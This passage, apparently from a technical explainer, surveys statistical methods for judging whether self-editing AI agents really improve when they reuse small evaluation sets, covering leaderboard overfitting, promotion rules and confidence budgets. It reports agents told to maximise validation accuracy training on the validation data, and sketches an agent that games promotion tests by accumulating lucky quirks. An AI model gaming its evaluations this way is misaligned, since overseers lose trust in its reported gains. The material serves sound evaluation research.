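| GEPA, questions on several documents | 9 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points | −0.8 points |
| SkillOpt, questions on several documents | 20 | 0.8 points | 5.9 points | −6.2 points |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 20 | 6.0 points | 6.2 points | 0.4 points |
| GEPA, mathematics | 3 | 6.0 points | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |

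A 6-point gain was unremarkable after 20 candidates but convincing after three. GEPA's mathematics result was the only one larger than luck would normally produce, and the only one that clearly held up. SkillOpt's test figures are a little harder to interpret because they compare the final skill with a prompt that had no skill document.

Passing such a check doesn't guarantee a better test score. With Qwen3.8-27B on the document questions, SkillOpt's selection score rose by 15.6 points while its test score fell by 3.2. Giummarra and colleagues did not simulate luck for that model, but the gain is far outside the range they found for DeepSeek, so something besides selection luck probably contributed.

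Other results are more encouraging. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the tasks used for tuning and 5.2 points on test tasks, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that the agent's score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks and from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks. The held-out gain was about 40% of the validation gain.

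### Testing a system that has not changed

An agent can measure part of the noise directly by scoring the same system twice. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, did this as a control in a study of models that train on their own answers. They gave Qwen3-8B the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero, with no training in between, so the answers should in theory have been identical. On the second pass, the model solved 6 problems it had failed before and failed 9 it had solved.

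The main cause was request batching. To save time, a server processes many requests together, and the grouping slightly affects the rounding in its calculations. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer and then everything that follows. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by varying how many requests they sent at once. With 64 requests in progress, 16 of the 200 results changed between two passes. When they sent one request at a time, only 4 changed. Other customers' requests on the same server may explain some of those 4.

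If the two passes had run in the opposite order, the unchanged model would have gained 9 problems and lost 6, and keep-if-better would have promoted it. PACE would almost certainly have rejected it, because 9 wins and 6 losses leave a wealth of 0.6.

Xu and colleagues also found that one such control isn't enough. They took 25 competition problems that the untrained model had failed in all of 128 attempts and gave it another 128 attempts. It solved 7 of them, each exactly once, so requiring at least two successes seemed to eliminate the false gains. But when they compared 11 evaluations of the untrained model with one another, 5.8% of such problems passed the stricter requirement. With only four evaluations, the estimate of this rate could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. They needed nine to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the full result.

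The extra evaluations required no additional runs, because every training experiment in the study began by scoring the untrained model. Xu and colleagues could still detect real changes when they used all 11 evaluations as the baseline. On 22 problems that the untrained model almost never solved, training on a stronger model's answers produced significant improvements on 8 to 11, compared with 0 to 2 for training on the model's own answers and none for the unchanged model.

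The shop's agent could do the same by answering the 40 emails ten times with its current instructions. If the number of emails it resolves often varies by three between runs, a gain of three does not show that a new instruction is better. Like the reruns by Bjarnason and colleagues, this measures only the agent's randomness, not the luck in which emails the shop picked.

Testing unchanged copies can also show how much of a winner's score comes from this randomness. If the agent normally tries four edits per round, it can occasionally test four copies of its current instructions instead and record the best score. If the best edit in a normal round wins by no more than the best copy usually does, it probably won by luck.

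## Machine-learning test sets reused thousands of times

Machine-learning researchers have scored models on the same few test sets for years, and the results of each attempt influence the next. A self-editing agent creates the same adaptive dependence on a much smaller scale. In theory this could make the scores meaningless, but scores on the best-studied test sets have remained largely reliable. This is the strongest evidence that an agent might safely reuse its own tasks.

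### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit predictions for test cases whose correct labels they can't see, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study how a contestant can climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the problem. If every label is yes or no, the contestant can do this:

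1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep those that score above 50%.
3. For each test case, give the answer that most of the kept submissions gave.

With 4,000 test cases, a random submission has a standard error of 0.8 points, and the kept ones score about 50.6% on average. Each of their answers is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and a majority vote among hundreds of them adds up these tiny advantages:

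| Random submissions | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote | Majority vote on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.1% | 81.4% | 50% |

The best of k random submissions exceeds 50% by at most about √(2 ln k) standard errors. The majority vote exceeds it by about 0.45 × √k standard errors, until it nears 100%. Blum and Hardt give the same √k growth for the error of an ordinary leaderboard. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and rounds the published scores. Limiting submissions helps, but rounding has to be very coarse to hide an advantage of half a percentage point.

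Small amounts of luck add up the same way in a library of useless skills, like the one for ten types of email. But agents rarely combine skills by majority vote, and their proposals are better than random, so the √k growth is a worst case.

The result depends on the ratio of submissions to test cases. On a test with 40 yes-or-no cases, 40 random submissions are enough for the majority vote to score a little over 70%.

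### Two ways to reveal less

The classic remedies limit how much each answer reveals about the test set. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published one of them, the reusable holdout, in 2015. An analyst asks questions about some training data, such as how accurate a model is on it. The system computes the answer on both the training data and a hidden holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with a little random noise. A budget limits how many of these noisy holdout answers the system can give.

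The shop's agent could try this with 40 practice emails and 40 hidden ones. But scores on two sets of that size differ by about 11 points through chance alone, so the threshold would have to be so large that checking against the hidden emails would seldom lead to a correction.

There is also a general limit. With n test cases, Blum and Hardt report, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions that depend on earlier answers, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard. Their own method, the Ladder, avoids this limit by keeping track of only the best score:

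1. Score the new submission privately.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

This defeats the majority-vote trick because a contestant can no longer tell which random submissions scored slightly above 50%. The proof works by counting the possible histories of feedback. If the margin is 2 points, the best score can rise at most about 50 times, so a history consists only of when those rises happened and how large they were. Far fewer histories are possible than if the contestant saw every score, and a standard correction can cover all of them.

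With k models and n test examples, the Ladder's worst-case error grows like (log k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for an ordinary leaderboard. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the Ladder and improved the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). No method can do better than √(log k / n), because comparing k models produces that much error even when nobody adapts to the results.

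The guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share results but each keep their own incumbent would be in the same position as a contestant with many accounts.

Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on the real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality. Its rankings did not differ significantly from Kaggle's, mainly because the contestants had barely overfitted.

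### New tests built like the old ones

The most direct way to check a heavily reused test set is to build a new one by the same procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) for CIFAR-10, a popular set of small pictures in ten classes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the check with a broader range of models and added ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes.

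Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet test, but the models ranked almost exactly as before. The newest models lost the least. Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test came with 1.7 points on the new one, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test came with 1.1. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most reuse. The 2019 paper therefore attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

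A model that gained 2 points on the old CIFAR-10 test gained about 3.4 on the new one, so the optimism gap was negative. The improvements were real, even though the absolute scores were misleading. An agent's developers can expect something similar if their held-out tasks are harder than the evaluation set, in which case selection luck doesn't explain the whole drop in scores.

Kaggle provides a second kind of evidence, because it ranks final submissions on a separate set of test cases. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final results of more than a hundred competitions. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, report that the comparison showed little evidence of substantial overfitting across a broad range of competitions.

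Bertran and colleagues also cite less reassuring evidence from a 2025 reanalysis by Lennart Schneider and colleagues of automatic searches for model settings. The searches often overfit to the validation data. The overfitting was usually mild, but it was sometimes bad enough that the search ended with settings worse than the defaults.

### Research agents and very short descriptions

Bertran and colleagues used agents to test one explanation for why reusing test sets does so little harm. They propose that successful machine-learning methods can be described in a few words, which leaves little room for the quirks of a particular test set. Agents allow a direct test because a new agent has only the information in its prompt, whereas a human researcher can't forget earlier test scores.

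In the main experiment, a Claude agent developed models for up to several hundred rounds on each of eight datasets, seeing its score on a validation set after each round. A second agent then described the resulting method in at most 32 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). A third agent tried to reproduce the result from only this description and the training data.

It came within 5% of the original score in 38 of 41 cases. For one language model with about 30 non-default choices, the description could shrink to 16 tokens without hurting performance, which collapsed at 8 tokens. The original agent's validation and held-out scores also stayed close throughout.

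The 5% criterion is rather loose. Agents given no description reached 91.1% on a dataset of film reviews and 79.2% on one of census records. In a related experiment, the search agents' best models reached 94.3% and 81.9%, so the agents without a description would also have met the criterion on both datasets. The result is more convincing on a gene-expression dataset, where agents without a description reached about 62% and the search ended near 75%.

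In the related experiment, the agent learned after each round only whether its new model had beaten the best one so far. On all eight datasets, it did at least as well on held-out data as the agent that saw full scores, so most of the useful information was in the yes-or-no answer.

This version of the Ladder also gives a guarantee that is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent may try T models and stops after at most K improvements. The number of possible feedback histories that end with improvement j is

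N = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

because the first model always counts as an improvement. With n test cases, all the scores of successive best models are then within

√( ln(2NK / 0.05) / 2n )

of their true values, with 95% probability. For 50 tries and at most 7 improvements, this gives:

| Test cases | Margin for the first model | Margin after the seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 points | 53 points |
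| 400 | 8 points | 17 points |
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 20,000 | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |

The margin of error doubles between the first model and the seventh improvement, whatever the size of the test. With 5,000 cases the increase is modest, but with 40 cases the margin is already poor before any reuse and becomes useless after it. Actual errors are usually much smaller than these bounds. Bertran and colleagues found gaps of at most 1.9 points between validation and held-out accuracy on five classification datasets with 5,000 to 50,000 validation cases.

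The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means, let them read the validation examples, and for several datasets used fewer examples or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score ended up more than 10% better than the held-out score. Agents working from a 128-token description reproduced none of these 38 scores, but they reproduced 58 of the other 64.

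This makes the method good at detecting blatant cheating like that of the agents, which had trained their models on the validation data. It provides less evidence about ordinary selection luck, which may add only a few points and would often fall within the 5% tolerance.

### Correcting the winner's score

Even if reuse leaves the ranking intact, the winner's score may still be too high. Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated a contest between two systems with the same true performance on a test of 500 questions. One system always submitted the best of three equally good versions, and the other tried more:

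| Versions the second system tried | Excess in its best score | How often it appeared to win |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

A benchmark that compares best scores therefore partly measures who tried more versions. In a similar simulation, the usual 95% confidence interval around the best of 50 versions contained the true value only 49% of the time because the interval, though wide enough, was centred too high.

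Their correction, called SIREN, starts when the search is over. It takes the shortlist of surviving versions and a set of questions that the search did not use, then:

1. splits the questions at random into two halves;
2. uses the scores on one half to give each version a weight, with more weight for higher scores;
3. computes the weighted average of the versions' scores on the other half;
4. repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.

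In each split, the questions that influence the weights don't count toward the reported score, so luck on those questions can't inflate it. Zhang and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

SIREN was tested on exam questions in mathematics and law, with 11 models, two search methods and four search budgets. The winner's plain score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of the reference value.

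Most of that difference probably isn't luck, though. The standard setting gives a version that scores 35% only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%, so SIREN's reference is close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best version may well be better than average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the winner's score was off by only 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. But that check treated the 1,100 to 1,250 available questions as if no others existed, so it can't detect luck in which questions the benchmark included.

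If an agent will deploy a single winner, scoring that winner once on unused tasks is simpler. SIREN is more useful for comparing whole search methods, or for an agent that chooses among several versions at random.

### Which explanations hold for a few dozen tasks

Reuse has done so little harm mainly because the test sets are large. ImageNet's original test set has 50,000 images. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 0.19 points, and the best of 1,000 useless variants would gain about 0.6 points from luck. The best of a million would gain less than one point. On the shop's 40 emails, the best of 1,000 useless instructions would gain about 25 points. Hu and Tang's loops showed the same dependence on test-set size.

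Real gains were also large compared with the noise. On the gene-expression data, the agents' accuracy rose from about 57% to 75%, a gain of more than 50 standard errors on 20,000 validation cases. By contrast, an instruction that raises the shop agent's success rate by 10 points gains only 1.3 standard errors. This explanation can still hold early in an agent's search, when a one-sentence prompt leaves plenty of room for improvement, but not once the remaining gains are small.

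Another explanation, from Horia Mania and colleagues in 2019, is that competing models make mostly the same mistakes. The scores of two models that agree on nearly every image can't differ much through luck, so a thousand similar models count as far fewer independent tries. Edited versions of one agent are similar too, but the agent's own randomness hides much of the similarity. If an edit changes the outcome of a tenth of the tasks and the other outcomes stay the same, the measured difference on 40 tasks has a standard error of 5 points. If each task instead has an independent 60% chance of success on every run, two identical agents disagree on 48% of the tasks on average, and the standard error is 11 points. Averaging over repeated runs would restore some of the protection that similarity gives against lucky differences.

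The argument from short descriptions is the one most likely to mislead, because an agent's heuristics are already short and so might seem safe. Whether a description is short enough depends on the size of the test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry about 530 bits, which is far too little to record the answers to 5,000 yes-or-no questions but more than enough to record the answers to 40. The instruction about blue kettles is only a few words long, and it fits one test email perfectly.

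Vitaly Feldman and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit, because a random guess is seldom right and so reveals little. An agent that writes free-form replies has the same protection, but loses it when it can read its failures and the correct answers.

Of the possible explanations, access to the test cases is the easiest for developers to control. Kaggle contestants and Bertran's agents normally saw only scores. The stress test changed several conditions at once, but on three of the eight datasets the only changes were the aggressive instruction and access to the validation examples. Even there, the agents trained on those examples. If an agent learns from failures, those failures should therefore come from separate tasks, and the evaluation set should return only a yes or no. Sun and colleagues built their promotion rule on this principle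 and measured the effect of reuse inside a self-improvement loop.

Hiding the tasks prevents most adaptive dependence, but it doesn't reduce the effect of luck when the shop picks the highest-scoring edit. The shop also needs more emails to get close to the safety of the large benchmarks. If it tries 1,000 useless edits, it needs about 6,400 tasks to keep the best one's lucky gain below 2 points on average. About 2,700 are enough if each edit changes the outcome of only a tenth of the tasks and the agent's runs are otherwise repeatable.

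## Two hundred rounds of self-improvement on one evaluation set

Even when an agent can't see the evaluation tasks, each promotion reveals something about them. Sun and colleagues designed a promotion rule that corrects for this leak, called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), and tested it in long self-improvement runs.

The task was to predict whether a patch of forest has a particular kind of tree cover, using data such as elevation and soil type. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model edited the settings of a standard machine-learning program for 200 rounds. In each round it proposed up to eight new versions, each with at most two changes, such as deeper decision trees or fewer data columns.

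The program learned from 50,000 training examples, and the model could see each version's results on 20,000 development examples. Each run used one separate evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples to decide every promotion. Sun and colleagues measured true performance on 50,000 held-out examples and did 30 runs at each evaluation-set size.

### A tree of possible searches

Under REUSE, the model learns only which candidate won promotion, if any. With eight candidates, there are nine possible answers per round.

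Suppose someone fixes the model's random seed and the development data before drawing the evaluation examples. This determines the candidates for round 1. It also determines what the model will propose in round 2 after each of the nine possible answers, and in round 3 after each of the 81 possible pairs of answers. In principle, one could write out the full tree of possible searches without looking at any evaluation examples.

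Every comparison in the tree is therefore an ordinary test between two versions that were not fitted to the evaluation set. The evaluation examples determine which path the real run follows through the tree, but a correction that covers every comparison in the tree also covers the ones on that path. So we can handle adaptive dependence by counting the comparisons in the tree and correcting for that many tests.

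The argument holds only if the evaluation examples are a random sample that played no part in the starting version or the development data, and if they influence the search only through the promotion decisions. If the model also received the scores, the tree would be unmanageably large, since eight scores on 2,000 examples have about 10²⁶ possible combinations in a single round. The Ladder limits leaderboard feedback for the same reason.

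### Dividing the error budget

REUSE starts with a budget α, the acceptable probability of making even one false promotion in the whole run. Sun and colleagues set it at 0.05. In round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets

δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × (t − 1 choose p) × K^(p+1) ]

The number of histories with p promotions is (t − 1 choose p) × K^p, because the promotions can fall in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds and each can go to any of K candidates. Another factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The terms t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) divide α among all possible round numbers and promotion counts. Since 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + … adds up to 1, the total never exceeds α, however long the run is.

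In round 1, with eight candidates, the budget per comparison is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1 × 8), or about 0.0016. By round 200, there are about 660 million possible histories with three promotions, and the budget is

0.05 / (40,200 × 20 × 1,293,699 × 4,096) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷

Half of each budget goes to a paired sign test, and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. To see what this demands of a candidate, suppose that it and the incumbent disagree on 200 of 2,000 examples:

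| Stage of the run | Budget per comparison | Disagreements the candidate must win | Measured gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.0016 | 123 of 200 | 2.3 points |
| Round 200, no earlier promotions | 0.00000008 | 139 of 200 | 3.9 points |
| Round 200, three earlier promotions | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 160 of 200 | 6.0 points |

The budget shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁴, but the required gain not even threefold. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain the test can reliably detect is roughly

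√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where d is the share of examples on which the two versions disagree and n is the size of the evaluation set. The budget δ appears only inside a logarithm, so even an enormous correction is affordable when n is large. With 10,000 examples and the same rate of disagreement, the last row of the table would require a gain of only 2.7 points.

### False promotions and real gains

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other rules. "Best of K" promotes the candidate with the largest measured gain. Four variants use the same rule but imitate published systems that keep an archive of earlier versions, and either show the best ones to the model or let it build on them. The PACE-style rule applies one test at the 0.05 threshold to each candidate, using all the examples, instead of a series of bets. The Bonferroni-style rule lowers the threshold to 0.05 divided by 1,600, the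 number of candidates a run could test.

With 2,000 evaluation examples, the results were:

| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all 30 runs | True gain | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| SICA-style archive | 12.3 | 72 of 370 | 6.36 points | 0.34 points |
| DGM-style archive | 6.4 | 34 of 193 | 3.89 points | 0.06 points |
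| Elite archive | 14.3 | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points | 0.47 points |
| Niche-elite archive | 12.3 | 71 of 370 | 6.46 points | 0.40 points |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

About 19% of best-of-K's promotions were false, but 94% of its total gain carried over to the held-out examples. Its final versions scored 7.47 points higher than the starting version on the evaluation set and 7.04 points higher on the held-out examples.

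Both can be true because the false promotions did little harm. The worst one lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. Even if all 75 had been that bad, they would have lowered accuracy by about 2.2 points per run. Real improvements in other rounds outweighed the harm from false promotions.

Enlarging the evaluation set to 10,000 examples reduced the number of false promotions only from 75 to 71, but it cut the optimism gap from 0.43 to 0.15 points. The worst false promotion now lowered performance by 0.61 points. This is probably because a more precise test lets the loop act on smaller differences, so it still makes mistakes, but smaller ones. The number of false promotions is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do.

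Real improvements were also unusually easy to find on this task, because the starting program used shallow decision trees and the model could make them deeper or use three times as many. The model could check its ideas on 20,000 development examples before proposing more. In Shawn's runs with no real improvement available, most promotions under the same keep-if-better rule were false, and the rule produced no gain.

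### The role of the development data

REUSE gained as much as best-of-K and three times as much as the Bonferroni-style rule. The budget formula probably contributed little to that gain, because the REUSE runs also searched differently.

In those runs, the model improved a draft using the development examples. The draft was tested on the evaluation set only when it was clearly ahead of the incumbent on the development data. In ten additional runs with the same settings, this happened only 4.3 times per run on average. Each test involved a single candidate, so K was 1, and t counted only the tests on the evaluation set. The fourth test, after three promotions, therefore had a budget of 0.05 / (20 × 20), or 0.000125, which requires a gain of 2.8 points in the example above. The budgets stayed far larger than those reached by a search that uses the evaluation set 200 times.

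Sun and colleagues also tried a version of REUSE that tests one candidate on the evaluation set in every round. With 2,000 examples, this version made 1.0 promotions per run, even fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule's 1.3. This suggests that most of REUSE's advantage came from using the development data first and the evaluation set rarely. With 10,000 examples, the Bonferroni-style rule gained 6.90 points and REUSE gained 7.19, a difference that chance could explain.

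Working on a draft may also have led to better programs. Four of the 30 REUSE runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44. A draft can collect several changes before it has to pass a test, which may have helped these runs reach settings that the other searches missed. Without those four runs, REUSE's average would be 6.5 points, below best-of-K.

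The experiment also gives no evidence that correcting for every possible history prevented any false promotions. The Bonferroni-style rule lacks that correction, and its model could see the evaluation scores, but none of the rule's 232 promotions across the two evaluation-set sizes were false. Its threshold was strict enough to keep out bad candidates despite anything the model learned from the scores.

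The final test does matter when the development data are poor. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and sent every draft that looked even slightly better on it to the final test. REUSE rejected all nine useless candidates and made 47 promotions, none of them false. Promoting all of these drafts without the final test led to six false promotions in ten runs, but the programs ended up about equally accurate either way.

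### How much of the gain the rule can prove

REUSE also reports a minimum improvement that it can guarantee from the evaluation set alone. The simplest way to calculate it is to add up the lower bounds for all the promotions. With 2,000 examples, this proved an average gain of only 0.92 points, although the true gain was 7.02, because the sum subtracts a separate margin of error for each promotion.

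Comparing the final version directly with the starting version subtracts only one margin, which raised the proven gain to 3.10 points. With 10,000 examples, the direct comparison proved 5.33 points of a true gain of 7.19, and the other method proved 2.67.

Comparing the first and last versions on unused examples would work better. If the two versions disagree on 15% of examples, a single comparison on 2,000 new ones would typically prove a gain of about 5.6 points. REUSE's guarantee is more useful when nobody can get new examples, or when someone must approve each promotion during the run.

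### New evidence for every promotion

Other methods that limit errors over a whole run go back to a 2003 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find when people can measure a system's quality only by testing it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a statistical test.

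One version of their method gives the kth test a budget of α/[k(k + 1)], so the tenth test has a threshold of 0.00045 when α = 0.05. The method doesn't need to count histories because it assumes that each promotion test uses new data, even if earlier results shaped the candidate.

A weaker option is to draw new random samples from a fixed pool of tasks, but passing the test then shows only that an instruction improves performance on that pool. If the pool contains an email about a blue kettle, an instruction written for that email improves performance on the pool and could legitimately pass.

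Wu and colleagues measured how many extra evaluations their rule needs in simulations of 2,000 runs with 40 rounds each. In one, a program adjusted the settings of a method for calculating integrals. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight samples, 76.5% of runs made at least one false promotion, and the final success rate was 75.8%. Their rule made no false promotions and reached 77.7%, but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 0.05 threshold for every test did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations. When the integrals had to be more accurate, even the eight-sample rule made no false promotions, so the extra testing had no benefit.

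The missed gains were much larger in a simulation where real improvements were small. With a 0.05 threshold for each test, the average run adopted 1.30 good changes. With the shared budget, it adopted 0.32 and lost about three quarters of the total improvement. The share of runs with a false promotion fell from 3.95% to 0.15%, but nearly all the false promotions it prevented were changes with no effect, so most of the improvement was lost to avoid mostly harmless mistakes.

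A better test could recover only part of this loss. For a typical small improvement, the chance of passing the tenth test was 4.6%. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same budget and number of observations could raise it above 14.6%.

They also prove that, if each test can use only a limited amount of evidence of this kind, a rule with a fixed total budget will eventually stop accepting changes. The proof gives no useful estimate of when this will happen, and it doesn't cover systems that can keep increasing the amount of evidence they collect per test.

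The method has been tried only briefly on a real learning system. It judged two proposed changes to an image classifier, each on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. It accepted the first, which gained 11.9 points. The second had looked 0.43 points better on development data, but where it and the current version disagreed, it was right 401 times and the current version 405 times, so the method rejected it. On held-out images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added only 0.04 points. A 2026 revision of the paper no longer counts the original version's learning experiments as certified improvements.

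### A gate that accepted nothing

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, by Biswa Sengupta of JPMorgan Chase, builds on this work and describes a larger system for software agents. The system's gate, which decides on promotions, runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and keeps a running confidence bound on the difference. The kth test gets a budget of α/[3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)]. These budgets also add up to α without a fixed limit on the number of edits. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when the agent writes its own proposals in response to earlier results.

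Sengupta tested the parts of the system separately with GPT-5.5 on 52 software repair tasks. With only the gate switched on, the agent solved 36 tasks, the highest score of any configuration. But the gate had not accepted any edits, so the agent was the same as in the control run, which solved 29. The seven-task difference was therefore due to chance.

The full system solved 34 tasks, five more than the control, and Sengupta attributes this gain to its other parts. Since the unchanged agent gained seven by luck, one run of each can't support that claim. A second model gained four tasks with the full system, which supports it slightly. The full system didn't include the gate, because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest of the system. The results therefore don't show how useful the gate's guarantee is in practice.

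### Allowing a share of bad promotions

A rule that allows no false promotions has to become stricter as the run goes on. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of promotions that are false. Its method, TRUST, can relax the threshold after each success, because one false promotion among ten is a smaller share than one among two.

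TRUST uses a betting test like PACE's. In the main experiment, the limit on the share was 30% and each run had 30 rounds. If the rule divides this 30% budget equally among the rounds, the first test has a threshold of 0.01. After nine promotions the threshold can rise to 0.10, unless a preset cap keeps it lower. A language model shifts budget toward the candidates it rates as promising. If its ratings are poor, the agent may miss improvements, but the guarantee still holds.

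The guarantee covers only promotions that lower true performance by at least 10 points, so the agent could lose 9 points several times without breaking the limit. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier study of medical software by Jean Feng and colleagues, which calls this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep".

TRUST also assumes a limit on how much reusing tasks can make a bad candidate look better than it is. With the main experiment's settings, it assumes that a candidate that truly loses 10 points will appear to lose at least 8 on tasks used in earlier rounds. Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right limit from data. An agent that reads its failures and writes instructions for those exact tasks could easily exceed the assumed limit.

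They compared five rules on questions about several documents, reading comprehension and programming, using two models and five runs per combination. There were 200 validation examples and 300 test examples for each kind of task. The table averages their results over the six combinations, and a promotion counts as false here if it failed to raise the test score:

| Promotion rule | Share of promotions that were false | Final gain | Largest drop during a run |
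|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 45.6% | 23.6 points | 4.96 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 points | 0.01 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | No promotions | 0 points | 0 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 2.8 points | 0 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 points | 0.05 points |

Language-model agents with a few hundred examples are very different from the forest task, but keep-if-better again made many false promotions and still achieved a large gain. Its final gain was 1.2 points below TRUST's, a difference that could be due to chance. As in Shawn's experiments, some of the "false" promotions were probably real improvements too small for the test set to detect.

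The two Statistical Gödel Machine rules accepted three changes in 60 runs and missed nearly all of the available improvement, partly because of the choice of test. On 200 examples, a simple Hoeffding test requires a measured gain of more than 17 points, even at a threshold of 0.05 with no correction for the number of tests. A paired sign test can detect much smaller gains when the two versions agree on most tasks.

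### Determined agents and small test sets

Sun and colleagues also show why a rule that guards against every possible agent has to demand more evidence after each promotion. Their proof describes an agent that learns about the evaluation set from promotion decisions alone:

1. The agent combines a small real improvement with an irrelevant quirk. It sizes the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the quirk happens to help on the evaluation set.
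2. Each promotion therefore reveals a lucky quirk.
3. After P promotions, the agent submits a candidate with a further dose of all P lucky quirks and no real improvement.

Bits of luck add up, as they do in the majority vote that defeats an ordinary leaderboard, and together they can pass any threshold that has not risen enough. To prevent this, the logarithm of the required evidence must grow roughly like P × ln(Kt/P), which is about how fast it grows in REUSE. The proof covers a particular class of threshold rules and uses graded scores, so it doesn't establish what pass-or-fail tests require.

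A language model that is only trying to improve a program is unlikely to search this way, which is consistent with the Bonferroni-style rule having no recorded failures. The correction for histories protects against an agent that does search this way, either because it was designed to or because training has rewarded it for passing the test.

For most agents, the amount of data is a more immediate obstacle. The forest program could classify thousands of examples with little computation, and it always gave the same answer to the same example. Running an agent on 2,000 tasks for every test would take much more. The agent also needs separate tasks to learn from, and Sun and colleagues had 20,000 examples for that purpose.

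With the shop's 40 emails, REUSE would be nearly useless. Even if the agent submits one candidate at a time, the first must resolve at least eight more emails than the incumbent to pass, and the second at least 11 more than the first. The shop's agent fails only 16 emails to begin with, so it could never earn a second promotion.

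## Changes to an agent's tools and prompts, tested on unseen tasks

An agent that rewrites its own harness attempts the same tasks again with each new version. The extra attempts raise the number of tasks it solves at least once, even if no rewrite improves the harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents' gains come from better harnesses or only from more attempts.

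### More attempts without learning

Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling software or recovering a damaged database, each with hidden tests. In *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an unchanged agent attempted every task five times. It passed 52 tasks every time, failed 16 every time and had mixed results on the other 21. It solved about 66% of the tasks in an average attempt, but solved 73 of the 89, or 82%, at least once. If someone tried five changes to the agent's tools or prompts that had no effect, and counted a task as solved if any version solved it, they would therefore report a gain of about 16 points.

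Wang and colleagues gave several methods the same budget of five attempts per task on version 2.1 of the benchmark. The scores are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each:

| Method | What changes between attempts | Score without tests | First-attempt score with tests | Solved at least once in five, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | – | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
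| Repeated sampling | Nothing | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Stepwise refinement | The agent reads a summary of its last attempt | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
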